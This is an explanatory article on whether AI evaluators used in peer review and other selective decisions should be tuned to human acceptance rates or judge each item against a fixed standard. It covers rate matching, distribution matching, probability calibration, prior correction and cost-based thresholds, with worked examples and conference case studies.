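# Calibrating AI evaluators to base rates versus judging each item on its merits

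## How AI evaluators entered selective decisions

An AI evaluator is a system, today nearly always built on a large language model (LLM), that reads a paper, an application, an exam script or a post and returns a score, a recommendation or a written assessment. Conferences, universities, exam boards and online platforms use these systems to help decide what to accept, admit, pass or remove. People made these decisions before, and many institutions know how often those people accepted an item (the human acceptance rate). An evaluator's operators can adjust it until it accepts about as often as people did, or they can have it score each item against a fixed standard and keep whatever acceptance rate results.

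The first option is called calibrating to a base rate. A base rate is the share of a pool that belongs to a given class. The term is ambiguous because the class can be "items that people accepted" or "items that meet the standard". The share that meets the standard is called the qualifying share. Nobody observes it directly, and it may differ from the human acceptance rate.

Most of the measurements come from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, and especially from computer science conferences, where the number of submissions has made the use of AI a pressing question. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports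 that the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them.

The number of places has not grown enough for venues to accept every decent paper. CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, accepted 1,702 of 6,730 papers in 2026, about a quarter, according to CHI 2026's *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (2026). Suppose such a venue asks an AI reviewer for recommendations, and it recommends accepting two thirds of the submissions.

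Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a study in which six OpenAI models, all since superseded, reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The prompts came from the conference's reviewer guidelines and set no target acceptance rate. Two models, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two thirds of the papers, and the other four accepted nearly all of them. The conference accepted under 25% of its submissions overall, but the 137 manuscripts may have included a larger share of accepted papers. The conference's rate is therefore only a rough comparison for o3 and GPT-5, though the other four models' leniency is hard to attribute to the sample.

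The venue's chairs could respond by raising the bar until the AI accepts a quarter of submissions (rate matching). This respects the number of places and treats the AI's scores as an arbitrary scale, which they may well be. But last year's acceptance rate reflected the places available and the quality of submissions that year. If more of this year's papers are good, matching that rate means rejecting good papers, and in a weak year it means accepting poor ones.

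The chairs could instead trust the scores, since a paper should be judged on its own content and there is evidence that AI has become very good at judging content. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews written by well-paid human experts and rated unusually good by editors and authors. But an AI can write better reviews and still put the line between accept and reject in the wrong place, and the venue doesn't have room for two thirds of the submissions.

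### Ten papers and a threshold

In an invented example, ten papers compete for three places. Only papers A, B and C meet the standard, though in real life nobody would know this for certain. A human panel has ranked all ten, and an AI evaluator has scored each from 1 to 10. The venue accepts papers that score at or above a threshold.

| Paper | Meets the standard | Human rank | AI score | Threshold 6.0 | Threshold 7.5 |
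|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 8.8 | accept | accept |
| B | yes | 2 | 8.1 | accept | accept |
| C | yes | 3 | 7.4 | accept | false reject |
| D | no | 4 | 7.9 | false accept | false accept |
| E | no | 5 | 6.7 | false accept | reject |
| F | no | 6 | 7.0 | false accept | reject |
| G | no | 7 | 6.2 | false accept | reject |
| H | no | 8 | 5.6 | reject | reject |
| I | no | 9 | 4.7 | reject | reject |
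| J | no | 10 | 5.1 | reject | reject |

A false accept is an accepted paper that doesn't meet the standard, and a false reject is a rejected paper that does. With a threshold of 6.0, the evaluator accepts seven papers, four of which are false accepts. With a threshold of 7.5, it accepts three papers, with one false accept and one false reject.

Two properties of the evaluator are at work. Ordering is how well it puts better papers above worse ones, whatever numbers it uses. Placement is where its scores sit relative to the threshold. Here the ordering is good and the placement at 6.0 is poor. Raising the threshold mends the placement, but no threshold can mend the mistake of scoring D above C. (At 7.2 the venue would accept A, B, C and D and make only one error, but it has three places.)

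Rank correlation and AUC measure how well the AI orders the papers, so both stay the same wherever the venue puts the threshold. Rank correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exact reversal) to 1 (identical). Between the AI's ranking and the panel's, it is 0.96. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen good paper outscores a randomly chosen bad one. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs and the AI orders 20 correctly, so the AUC is 0.95.

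Measures of decisions do depend on the threshold. Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is 60% at a threshold of 6.0 and 80% at 7.5. It overstates how well evaluators judge in selective settings. An evaluator that rejected all ten papers unread would score 70%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. Rejecting everything then scores 0.50, while the AI scores 0.71 at the lower threshold and 0.76 at the higher one.

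Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At a cutoff of 6.0, the AI accepts 70% of papers, while 30% deserve acceptance. Accepting the same share at random would be right 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The AI is right 60% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.31. At a cutoff of 7.5, kappa is 0.52.

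Real studies lack the second column of the table, so researchers usually substitute the human decision. A "false accept" then means only that the AI accepted something the committee rejected.

*PaperScorer* (2026) presents a family of models trained to predict conference decisions from a paper's content. When an AI reviewing agent, Claude Code, received PaperScorer's estimate of each paper's chance of acceptance, its decision accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, mainly because it wrongly accepted fewer papers. This gain can't be attributed solely to adjusting for the usual acceptance rate, because the estimates differed from paper to paper and could have improved the agent's ranking of the papers as well as its cutoff for accepting them.

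### AI reviews without scores

The largest deployments so far have avoided the problem by not having the AI produce numbers. AAAI-26, which reviewed papers from August to November 2025, gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) ruled out AI scores, ratings, recommendations and estimates of the chance of acceptance. Human committee members made all the decisions, but they could read the AI reviews.

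The system examined a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, with access to a code interpreter and web search where useful. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The widest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents also judged the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

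The most frequent criticism in the written comments, weak judgment of novelty, significance and impact, matters more for selection. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in published papers, and the system caught 76% of those that concerned correctness but only 45% of those that concerned significance. At a venue that rejects most submissions, many rejected papers contain no outright error, and the decision depends on how much the work matters. An evaluator that is excellent at finding mistakes can still have little basis for those decisions.

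Among committee respondents, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. The effect on acceptance is unclear, since an evaluation can change in either direction. AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, still without ratings or recommendations. Reviewers now see the AI review only after they have submitted their own, which at least keeps it from influencing their first scores.

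In 2026, ICML instead tested what happens when human reviewers use LLMs. A conservative policy banned all LLM use in reviewing. A permissive policy allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper for them. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organizers moved a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the conservative policy and left 15,191 under the permissive one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mean scores on the six-point scale were 3.31 and 3.32.

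Reviewers were also randomized, which allowed a tighter comparison using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each policy. The average difference in score was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). If permission to use LLMs made reviewers more generous, the effect was tiny.

However, the trial compared policies, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use that it forbade. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive policy. LLM use therefore differed between the two groups, but by less than intended, and the comparison cannot detect a shift common to both. The result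 also isn't direct evidence about an AI that issues its own scores. Kim and colleagues found that 53.9% of the 1,457 participants who answered favored some pilot of labelled AI reviews, and 29.9% opposed it.

Other large machine learning conferences also keep AI in an assisting role. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help if reviewers disclose it and report the assessment they wrote themselves. NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without LLM help, with open-ended LLM help, or with more structured help.

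### Where an AI score has counted

The clearest exception is Agents4Science, a small one-day online conference in October 2025 that invited papers with AI systems as lead authors and used AI reviewers to screen them. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, with the same instructions. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organizers accepted 48 after weighing the AI and human reviews.

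The three models agreed moderately on which papers were better, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, but their scores sat at different levels. GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23, so the average paper cleared the threshold under Gemini and fell far short of it under GPT-5. The organizers had tuned the instructions beforehand, on past ICLR papers, to maximize the correlation between AI and human scores. Correlation does not change when an evaluator adds two points to every score, so this tuning could not have pulled the three averages together.

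On the 79 papers with a human score, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, and Gemini's by 2.73. No human expert scored the 174 papers below the threshold, so the conference can check for the AI reviewers' false accepts but not their false rejects.

CHI, a much larger venue, came close to giving an AI assessment a formal role. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* describes an automated tool that assesses each submission against a rubric covering originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity. If the assessment pointed towards early rejection, a committee member would read the paper and judge it, and two more senior people would have to confirm any rejection. By late August 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) listed the tool as not used in that year's reviewing. Even when humans confirm every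 rejection, the threshold in such a design matters a good deal because it determines which papers get the extra scrutiny.

### Fixed capacity and open-ended decisions

How much this matters depends on whether the institution has a fixed number of places, as conferences and university admissions usually do, at least roughly. With three places and one evaluator scoring every paper, a conference can accept the top three and ignore the scale. Adding two points to every score in the table above would not change which three get in. Uniform leniency is then harmless, but leniency stops being harmless when different evaluators score different items. If Agents4Science had given each paper to only one of its three models, a paper scored by Gemini would have started nearly two points ahead of one scored by GPT-5.

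A pass-fail examination has no fixed number of passes, and a platform that removes harmful posts has no quota of removals, so all items can pass, or none. The threshold alone determines how many do, and a misplaced threshold leads directly to wrong decisions.

The position paper track at NeurIPS in 2026 worked this way, though it scored papers for AI-written text, not quality. The track required papers to be substantially human-written, and the chairs used Pangram to compute the share of each paper's text segments that the detector classed as AI-generated. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) based on that score and, for many, supporting evidence such as the authors' own declarations. There was no quota for rejections. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or higher with Pangram's default segments of 250 to 350 words, compared with 12.7% with segments of about 100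 words. The chairs chose the shorter segments to avoid wrongful accusations, accepting that the detector would miss more AI-written papers.

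## What matching a base rate can mean

People use "calibrating to the base rate" for four different operations. Rate matching moves the threshold until the evaluator accepts a target share of items. Distribution matching changes the scores so that their overall distribution matches that of human scores. Probability calibration turns each score into a probability, such as a 35% chance that a paper meets the standard. Prior correction adjusts a probability that was right for one pool to fit a pool with a different base rate, which statisticians call the prior.

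| Operation | What the operator needs | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate matching | A target rate | The threshold | Every score, and the ordering |
| Distribution matching | Human scores for comparable items | The scores | The ordering, apart from ties |
| Probability calibration | Items with known outcomes | The scores, which become probabilities | The ordering, apart from ties |
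| Prior correction | The base rates of the old pool and the new one | The probabilities | The ordering |

A strictly increasing transformation keeps the higher-scoring item higher. Some methods are only non-decreasing, so they can turn two different scores into the same number, but they can't reverse a pair. This is why every row keeps the ordering, and why none of the four operations can put paper C above paper D in the ten-paper example.

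This guarantee holds only if the same transformation applies to the whole pool. If a conference adjusts the scores of its theory papers and its ethics papers separately, papers from the two fields can change places in the ranking.

### A pool of 1,000 papers

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 250 meet its standard, so the qualifying share is 25%. An AI evaluator scores them on an arbitrary scale. The scores of the 750 papers that don't qualify follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores of the 250 qualifying papers follow a normal curve with the same variance but a mean of 1.

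The two curves overlap a good deal, and the evaluator's AUC is 0.76. *Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly lower AUC of 0.71 for a real evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured against the actual decisions on 504 ICLR papers.

With a lenient threshold of −0.5, the evaluator accepts about 752 papers, 233 of them correctly, and only about 46% of its decisions overall are correct.

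### Moving the threshold

At a threshold of 0.98, the evaluator accepts 250 papers, so its acceptance rate matches the share of papers that are good. Of the papers it accepts, 127 are good and 123 are not. It also rejects 123 of the 250 good papers.

The two kinds of error are equal by arithmetic. The accepted papers are the right accepts plus the false accepts. The qualifying papers are the right accepts plus the false rejects. If the two totals are equal, false accepts must equal false rejects. This is true of any evaluator, however good or bad:

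| Evaluator that accepts 250 of the 1,000 | Good papers accepted | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ordering | 250 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The AI evaluator | 127 | 123 | 123 | 75.4% |
| A lottery (on average) | about 63 | about 187 | about 187 | 62.5% |
| Perfectly reversed ordering | 0 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

A matched rate therefore doesn't show whether the evaluator chose the right papers, and real models have matched the human acceptance rate while choosing badly. An evaluator that accepts as many papers as humans did will always have equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so this balance is not evidence of fairness or good calibration.

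The AI evaluator's accuracy of 75.4% is also barely better than the 75% a conference would get by rejecting every paper. The gap is wider on balanced accuracy, where the evaluator gets 0.67 and rejecting everything gets 0.50. About half of the accepted papers are good, compared with a quarter in a lottery. The evaluator's scores are therefore informative, but not enough to fill 250 places with good papers.

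If the target is a human acceptance rate that differs from the share of papers that qualify, the numbers of false rejects and false accepts will differ too. False rejects minus false accepts equals qualifying papers minus accepted papers. A conference that has always accepted 20%, and so accepts 200 of these papers, will make 50 more false rejects than false accepts, however well its evaluator ranks them.

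Rate matching is easy because it requires no labelled examples, only a target rate and a pool of scores. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) uses it in a simulated venue that relies on one AI reviewer and accepts the top 27.4% of papers by rating, the same share that ICLR accepted in 2026. The study also has each paper reviewed a second time under identical conditions, because a reviewer that isn't fully consistent would reject some of the accepted papers on a second reading. The acceptance rate wouldn't show this inconsistency, since it would be 27.4% both times.

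There is a good argument for ignoring an evaluator's scale and using only its ranks. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compared two models on the same data. Model A ordered items well (an AUC of 0.79), but its scores were poor as probabilities. Model B ordered them less well (0.67), and its scores were closer to true probabilities. The authors averaged each model's loss over every possible relative cost of the two errors, with two ways of setting the threshold. One way took the scores at face value as probabilities. The other used them only as ranks and fixed the share of positive predictions from outside. (The outside number was the relative cost of the errors, not a base rate, so this is a close relative of rate matching and not quite the same thing.)

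Using only the ranks of the scores cut model A's loss from 0.328 to 0.188 but raised model B's slightly, from 0.231 to 0.248. So fixing the rate helps most when an evaluator ranks items well but its scale is arbitrary, and it discards information when the scores themselves are already meaningful.

### Copying the human distribution

Distribution matching goes further than rate matching because it changes the scores themselves. The simplest version adjusts the mean and the spread:

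new score = a × old score + b

where a is the standard deviation of the human scores divided by that of the AI scores, and b is whatever constant makes the two means equal. In the 1,000-paper pool, the AI scores have an overall mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.09. If human scores for the same papers average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, an AI score of 0.98 becomes 6.0.

After this adjustment, the AI scores have the same average and spread as the human scores, but the same share of papers will score above a given threshold only if the two distributions also have the same shape, which they often don't. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, found that human reviewers mostly gave scores from 3 to 6, whereas one DeepSeek model's scores clustered at 2 and 8, and no choice of a and b can turn those two peaks into one.

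Quantile mapping copies the shape as well. It finds the share of AI scores at or below a given score, then substitutes the human score with the same share at or below it:

new score = F_H⁻¹(F_AI(old score))

Here F_AI gives the share of AI scores at or below a value, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score at that share. An AI score of 0.98 is higher than three quarters of the AI scores in the pool, so it becomes the human score that is higher than three quarters of the human scores. If human reviewers accepted their top quarter, applying their threshold to the converted scores selects the same 250 papers as rate matching. Quantile mapping is in effect rate matching at every threshold at once. It is worth the extra work when people have to read AI scores alongside human ones or average the two, but it doesn't improve the choice of papers.

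*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested quantile mapping and a range of other methods on five sets of AI-written text that people had rated from 1 to 5. Quantile mapping reduced the median error of the AI judges by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches with the human score to 55%. But the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494 after calibration, so the judges were no better at telling good text from bad.

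The method needs a set of human-scored items, though not a huge one. With 200 items, the methods tested typically gave results 5 or 6% worse than their best. The type of task mattered more. None of the methods worked well on a benchmark in which every item had its own scoring rubric.

A fixed mapping from old scores to new ones also can't break ties. *PRAIB* recommends normalizing scores or matching distributions before ratings from some models could replace human ones, but any fixed mapping gives all the papers with an 8 the same new score. It can space the groups more sensibly, but a conference still can't use the scores to choose between papers in the same group.

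Ratings can also match across the whole pool but differ within parts of it. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) applied the mean-and-spread adjustment to four models' ratings of ICLR 2024 submissions, which made the overall means match those of human reviewers. All four models still rated learning theory papers 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, and they rated papers on AI ethics and society higher. With a single threshold for the whole conference, fewer theory papers and more ethics and society papers would be accepted than under the human scores.

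Adjusting each field separately would remove these gaps, but it would also copy whatever habits human reviewers have in each field, and those habits differ. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) estimates, for each of 278 topics, the human score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance, and that score varies from topic to topic. It also standardizes scores within each year to remove shifts in the scale. This is reasonable for its purpose, but it would also erase any real change in the average quality of submissions.

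Operators often try to get the same effect by telling the model to be stricter. A prompt is not a transformation of existing scores, however. The model judges the papers afresh, and the ordering can change. Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten different prompts for the same 7,083 papers:

| Prompt | Mean AI score minus mean human score | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic review form | 1.46 | 0.377 |
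| Adds guidance on how selective to be | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| Also adds past score patterns and an instruction to lower the rating | 0.05 | 0.321 |
| Standard review prompt | 1.33 | 0.423 |

Of the ten prompts, the one that came closest to the human mean produced the worst ranking, while the standard prompt, which was far too generous, produced the best. Subtracting 1.33 points from every score under the standard prompt would have matched the human mean exactly and kept the correlation at 0.423. Guidance on selectivity didn't harm the ranking, so strict prompts aren't bad in themselves, but adjusting the scores afterward is safer.

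### Turning scores into probabilities

An evaluator's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 35% of the papers to which it gives a probability of 0.35 turn out to qualify. To calibrate them, an operator needs papers with known outcomes and a curve that converts scores into probabilities.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

In the 1,000-paper pool, the right values are a = −1.60 and b = 1. With these values, a paper scoring −0.5 has an 11% chance of qualifying, one scoring 0.98 has a 35% chance, and one scoring 1.60 has a 50% chance.

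Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and fits the best set of steps that never go down as the score rises. For the earlier ten papers, it would give A and B a probability of 1, C and D a probability of 0.5, and the other six a probability of 0. It can't rank C above D, because the evaluator didn't, so it averages the two. The method is risky with little data, as it is here, since ten papers can't justify certainty about eight of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression overfitted when scores were bunched on a few values, as review scores usually are, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default.

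These methods can correct harshness as well as leniency. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of LLMs scored diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts. Isotonic regression, fitted to 330 expert scores, raised the jury's scores and also moved them closer together, because the scale stopped at 5.

Calibrated probabilities match the base rate in that their average over the pool equals it. In the 1,000-paper pool, they add up to 250, the number of qualifying papers. But only about 110 papers have a probability above one half. The remaining qualifying papers are scattered among hundreds with middling or low probabilities, and the evaluator can't tell which ones they are.

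*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes the same effect in a comparison of LLM judges with workers' ratings. Isotonic calibration almost eliminated the average gap between the judges and the workers. But the calibrated predictions were less spread out than the real ratings, so counting the predictions that reached 7 would understate the number of real ratings that did. A constant set without looking at the judge's output removed the average gap about as well. Similarly, if 25% of papers qualify, a conference could assign every paper a 25% chance of qualifying and be perfectly calibrated, but those predictions wouldn't help it choose which papers to accept.

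A better test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), because it penalizes uninformative probabilities as well as wrong ones. After Platt scaling, Macharla Vasu and colleagues obtained 0.215 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.238 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.243 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better and a constant probability scored 0.250. Even the best model was therefore only slightly informative. The outcome was acceptance by ICLR, so the probabilities are estimates of whether a committee would accept a paper, which can differ from whether the paper met a given standard.

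### Where the costs of errors put the threshold

With probabilities in hand, an institution can ask which threshold does the least harm. The answer depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let A be the cost of a false accept and R the cost of a false reject, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a paper with probability p of qualifying, accepting it costs (1 − p) × A on average, and rejecting it costs p × R. Acceptance is the better choice when the first amount is no larger than the second, which means

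p ≥ A / (A + R)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule and points out that the best decision can go against the more likely class. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much money if the payment were fraudulent.

The rule can also be written in terms of the raw score. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a paper qualifies are the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by a likelihood ratio that measures the evidence in its score s:

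p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × [f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

Here q is the qualifying share, f₁(s) is how common the score is among good papers, and f₀(s) is how common it is among the others. Putting the two formulas together gives the likelihood-ratio rule. Accept a paper when

f₁(s) / f₀(s) ≥ (A / R) × (1 − q) / q

For the two normal curves in the example, the likelihood ratio works out as e^(s − 0.5). With a qualifying share of 25% and equal costs, it has to reach 3, so the threshold is 0.5 + ln 3, or about 1.60. Other costs give very different thresholds:

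| Cost of a false reject relative to a false accept | Lowest acceptable probability | Threshold | Papers accepted | Of which good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.67 | 2.29 | 33 | 25 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 1.60 | 110 | 69 |
| 1.9 times | 0.35 | 0.98 | 250 | 127 |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 0.50 | 404 | 173 |
| 8 times | 0.11 | −0.50 | 752 | 233 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is the one with the highest accuracy, which is 77.8% for this evaluator. It accepts 110 papers, less than half the number that qualify. Matching the qualifying share is best only if a false reject is about 1.9 times as bad as a false accept. The threshold of −0.5, which looked far too lenient, is right for an institution that considers a false reject eight times as bad. That weighting might well suit a screening stage that only removes hopeless papers before human review.

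In this rule, the base rate still sets how much evidence a paper needs, and the rarer good papers are, the more evidence each one needs. But it doesn't set how many papers to accept, which depends on the costs and the quality of the evaluator. If good papers averaged 3 on the scale instead of 1, the equal-cost threshold would accept about 241, close to the 250 that qualify. When most papers are bad, a weak evaluator makes the fewest errors by accepting only a few, because it can't be confident about more.

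If the rule would accept 404 papers but the conference has only 250 places, it takes the top 250 and the threshold is 0.98 after all. If the rule would accept 110, the conference must either leave 140 places empty or fill them with papers that are more likely than not to fall short. Most conferences would fill them, which is defensible but means they regard an empty place, or a good paper turned away, as worse than a weak paper in the programme. Rate matching relies on the same judgment implicitly.

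### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

A probability is only calibrated for a particular pool. If the share of good papers changes, the same score should lead to a different probability, even though the paper and the evaluator are unchanged. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction. With an old base rate q₁ and a new one q₂, it is

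new p = p × (q₂ / q₁) / [p × (q₂ / q₁) + (1 − p) × (1 − q₂) / (1 − q₁)]

Suppose an evaluator learned from a pool in which half the papers qualified, and it gives a paper a 0.70 probability of qualifying. In the new pool, only a quarter qualify. Multiplying 0.70 by the ratio of the new share of qualifying papers to the old gives 0.70 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.35. The same calculation for not qualifying gives 0.30 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 0.45. The corrected probability is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.45), or about 0.44.

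Counting papers gives the same result. Of 100 old-pool papers given a probability of 0.70, 70 are good and 30 are bad. The old pool had one bad paper for every good one, and the new pool has three, so for every 70 good papers with this score there are now 90 bad ones instead of 30. The share of good papers at this score is therefore 70 out of 160, or 44%.

The correction can reverse a decision. If false accepts and false rejects are equally bad, the paper passes at its uncorrected probability of 0.70 but fails at its corrected probability of 0.44. In the 1,000-paper example, an evaluator that kept assuming a 50% base rate and accepted every paper at 0.5 or above would accept 404 papers, with an accuracy of 69%. After the correction, it would accept 110, with an accuracy of 77.8%. The uncorrected evaluator makes the same decisions as a corrected one that treats a false reject as three times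 as bad as a false accept, even though nobody chose that weighting. Some apparent leniency may therefore come from assuming too high a base rate.

Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two classes of equal size. When one class made up only 10% of the new data, supplying the true share raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 30% the gain was smaller, from 88.6% to 90.0%. At 50% no correction was needed because the class shares were the same as in training.

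Studies of AI reviewers often create this mismatch because balanced samples are convenient. Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 research areas, whereas ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions that year. A calibrated probability of 0.70 in their sample would correspond to about 0.47 at ICLR.

The formula requires both the old and new base rates. For a trained classifier, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes, the old base rate is the class mix of its training data. An LLM that states a probability when asked has no recorded class mix of this kind. The practical solution is to calibrate its scores on labelled papers first and use their class mix as the old base rate. The new base rate, the share of new papers that qualify, is usually unknown too, and estimating it is a separate problem.

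The correction also makes the strong assumption that items within each class look the same as before. This year's good papers must be as good as last year's and receive the same range of scores, the same must hold for bad papers, and only the proportions may change. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a model that predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics, offers hospitals this correction so that they can enter their local rate of resistance. The assumption, which *ARMD-Predict* states openly, is plausible there because resistant bacteria may look much the same in two cities.

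A fixed likelihood ratio is less plausible for papers or applications, whose authors adapt. Suppose AI writing tools make weak papers more polished, and their average score rises from 0 to 0.5 while the good papers still average 1. The paper with the corrected probability of 44% now has a 31% chance of qualifying, but the formula still gives 44% because it uses the old likelihood ratio.

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, warn that in practice the assumption is hard to satisfy or even to check. A rough correction can still be better than none. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) moved emotion classifiers between datasets whose labels didn't mean quite the same thing, and adjusting the probabilities using only the known base rates halved their excess error, from 0.112 to 0.055. No base-rate correction could remove the rest. An institution can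 check the assumption for itself by having people judge a fresh sample of papers, then comparing the scores of the good and bad ones with the scores each group received the year before.

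## What judging an item on its merits requires

All four operations adjust an evaluator to facts about a whole pool. The alternative is to judge each item on its merits, a phrase people often use without saying what it would take. Three conditions make it testable:

1. Pool independence: an item's score doesn't depend on which other items are in the pool. To test this, an institution replaces the other items and scores the item again.
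2. History independence: the score doesn't depend on how many items the evaluator has already accepted. The test is to move the item to a different place in the sequence.
3. Repeatability: the item gets the same score when the same evaluator scores it again.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An evaluator that gave every paper a 6, or scored papers by page count, would meet all of them. They also apply to scores, not decisions. A conference can score every paper separately and then accept the top 250. Its scores can still meet all three conditions, even though each paper's acceptance depends on how the others scored.

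### Fixed and relative standards

In educational testing, an assessment can be criterion-referenced or norm-referenced. A criterion-referenced assessment compares an item with a fixed description of what is good enough, as a driving test does, so everyone can pass. A norm-referenced assessment compares it with a group. If a school gives an A to the top tenth of a class, for example, the other nine tenths will miss the A however well they do.

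In the invented pool of 1,000 papers, 250 met the standard, and a threshold of 0.98 resulted in 250 acceptances. Suppose that next year 400 papers meet the standard, and that good and bad papers get the same range of scores as before. A conference that keeps its threshold at 0.98 accepts about 301 papers. A conference that keeps accepting a quarter of papers must raise its threshold to about 1.15. Both conferences would have accepted a paper scoring 1.10 in the first year, but the one that accepts a quarter would reject it in the second.

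Criterion-referencing is harder to run than norm-referencing because it needs a fixed standard, described well enough for different evaluators to apply it in the same way. The two also mix in practice, since people who write a fixed standard usually have in mind what past candidates have achieved.

### Criteria that involve comparison

Even a comparative criterion such as novelty can be applied independently of the pool. A paper can only be novel compared with other work, but that work can be the published literature rather than the other submissions. If two submissions contain the same new idea, both are novel by that test. The committee may not want to accept both, but that is a decision about the programme and needn't change either score.

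Repeatability is harder to test when the evaluator scores novelty, because the literature grows. A paper that was novel in January may not be novel in December, so its score can change for a good reason. A fair test gives the evaluator the same cut-off date for earlier work both times.

Significance is harder to judge on its merits because "important" usually means more important than most work in the field, and a reviewer's sense of that work may come largely from the other submissions they have just read. A venue can name a fixed reference group, such as the papers it published over the past three years, but it can't remove the comparison. In *Daily Horizons*, their study of business school interviews, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) sensibly allow that an applicant's merit may depend partly on that year's applicants, but not on the few who happen to be interviewed on the same day.

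Calibrated probabilities violate pool independence by design. In the previous section, a paper's chance of qualifying fell from 0.70 to 0.44 when it moved to a pool with fewer good papers, though the paper hadn't changed. Its author could fairly object to losing a place because other people had submitted weak work. But the evaluator's evidence is imperfect, and ignoring how rare good papers are would lead to more mistakes. Pool independence is therefore a reasonable requirement for the evidence an evaluator draws from a paper, but too strict for the probability an institution computes from that evidence. The conflict shrinks as evaluators improve, because the base rate has less effect on the probability when the evidence is strong.

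### Quotas hidden in the scale

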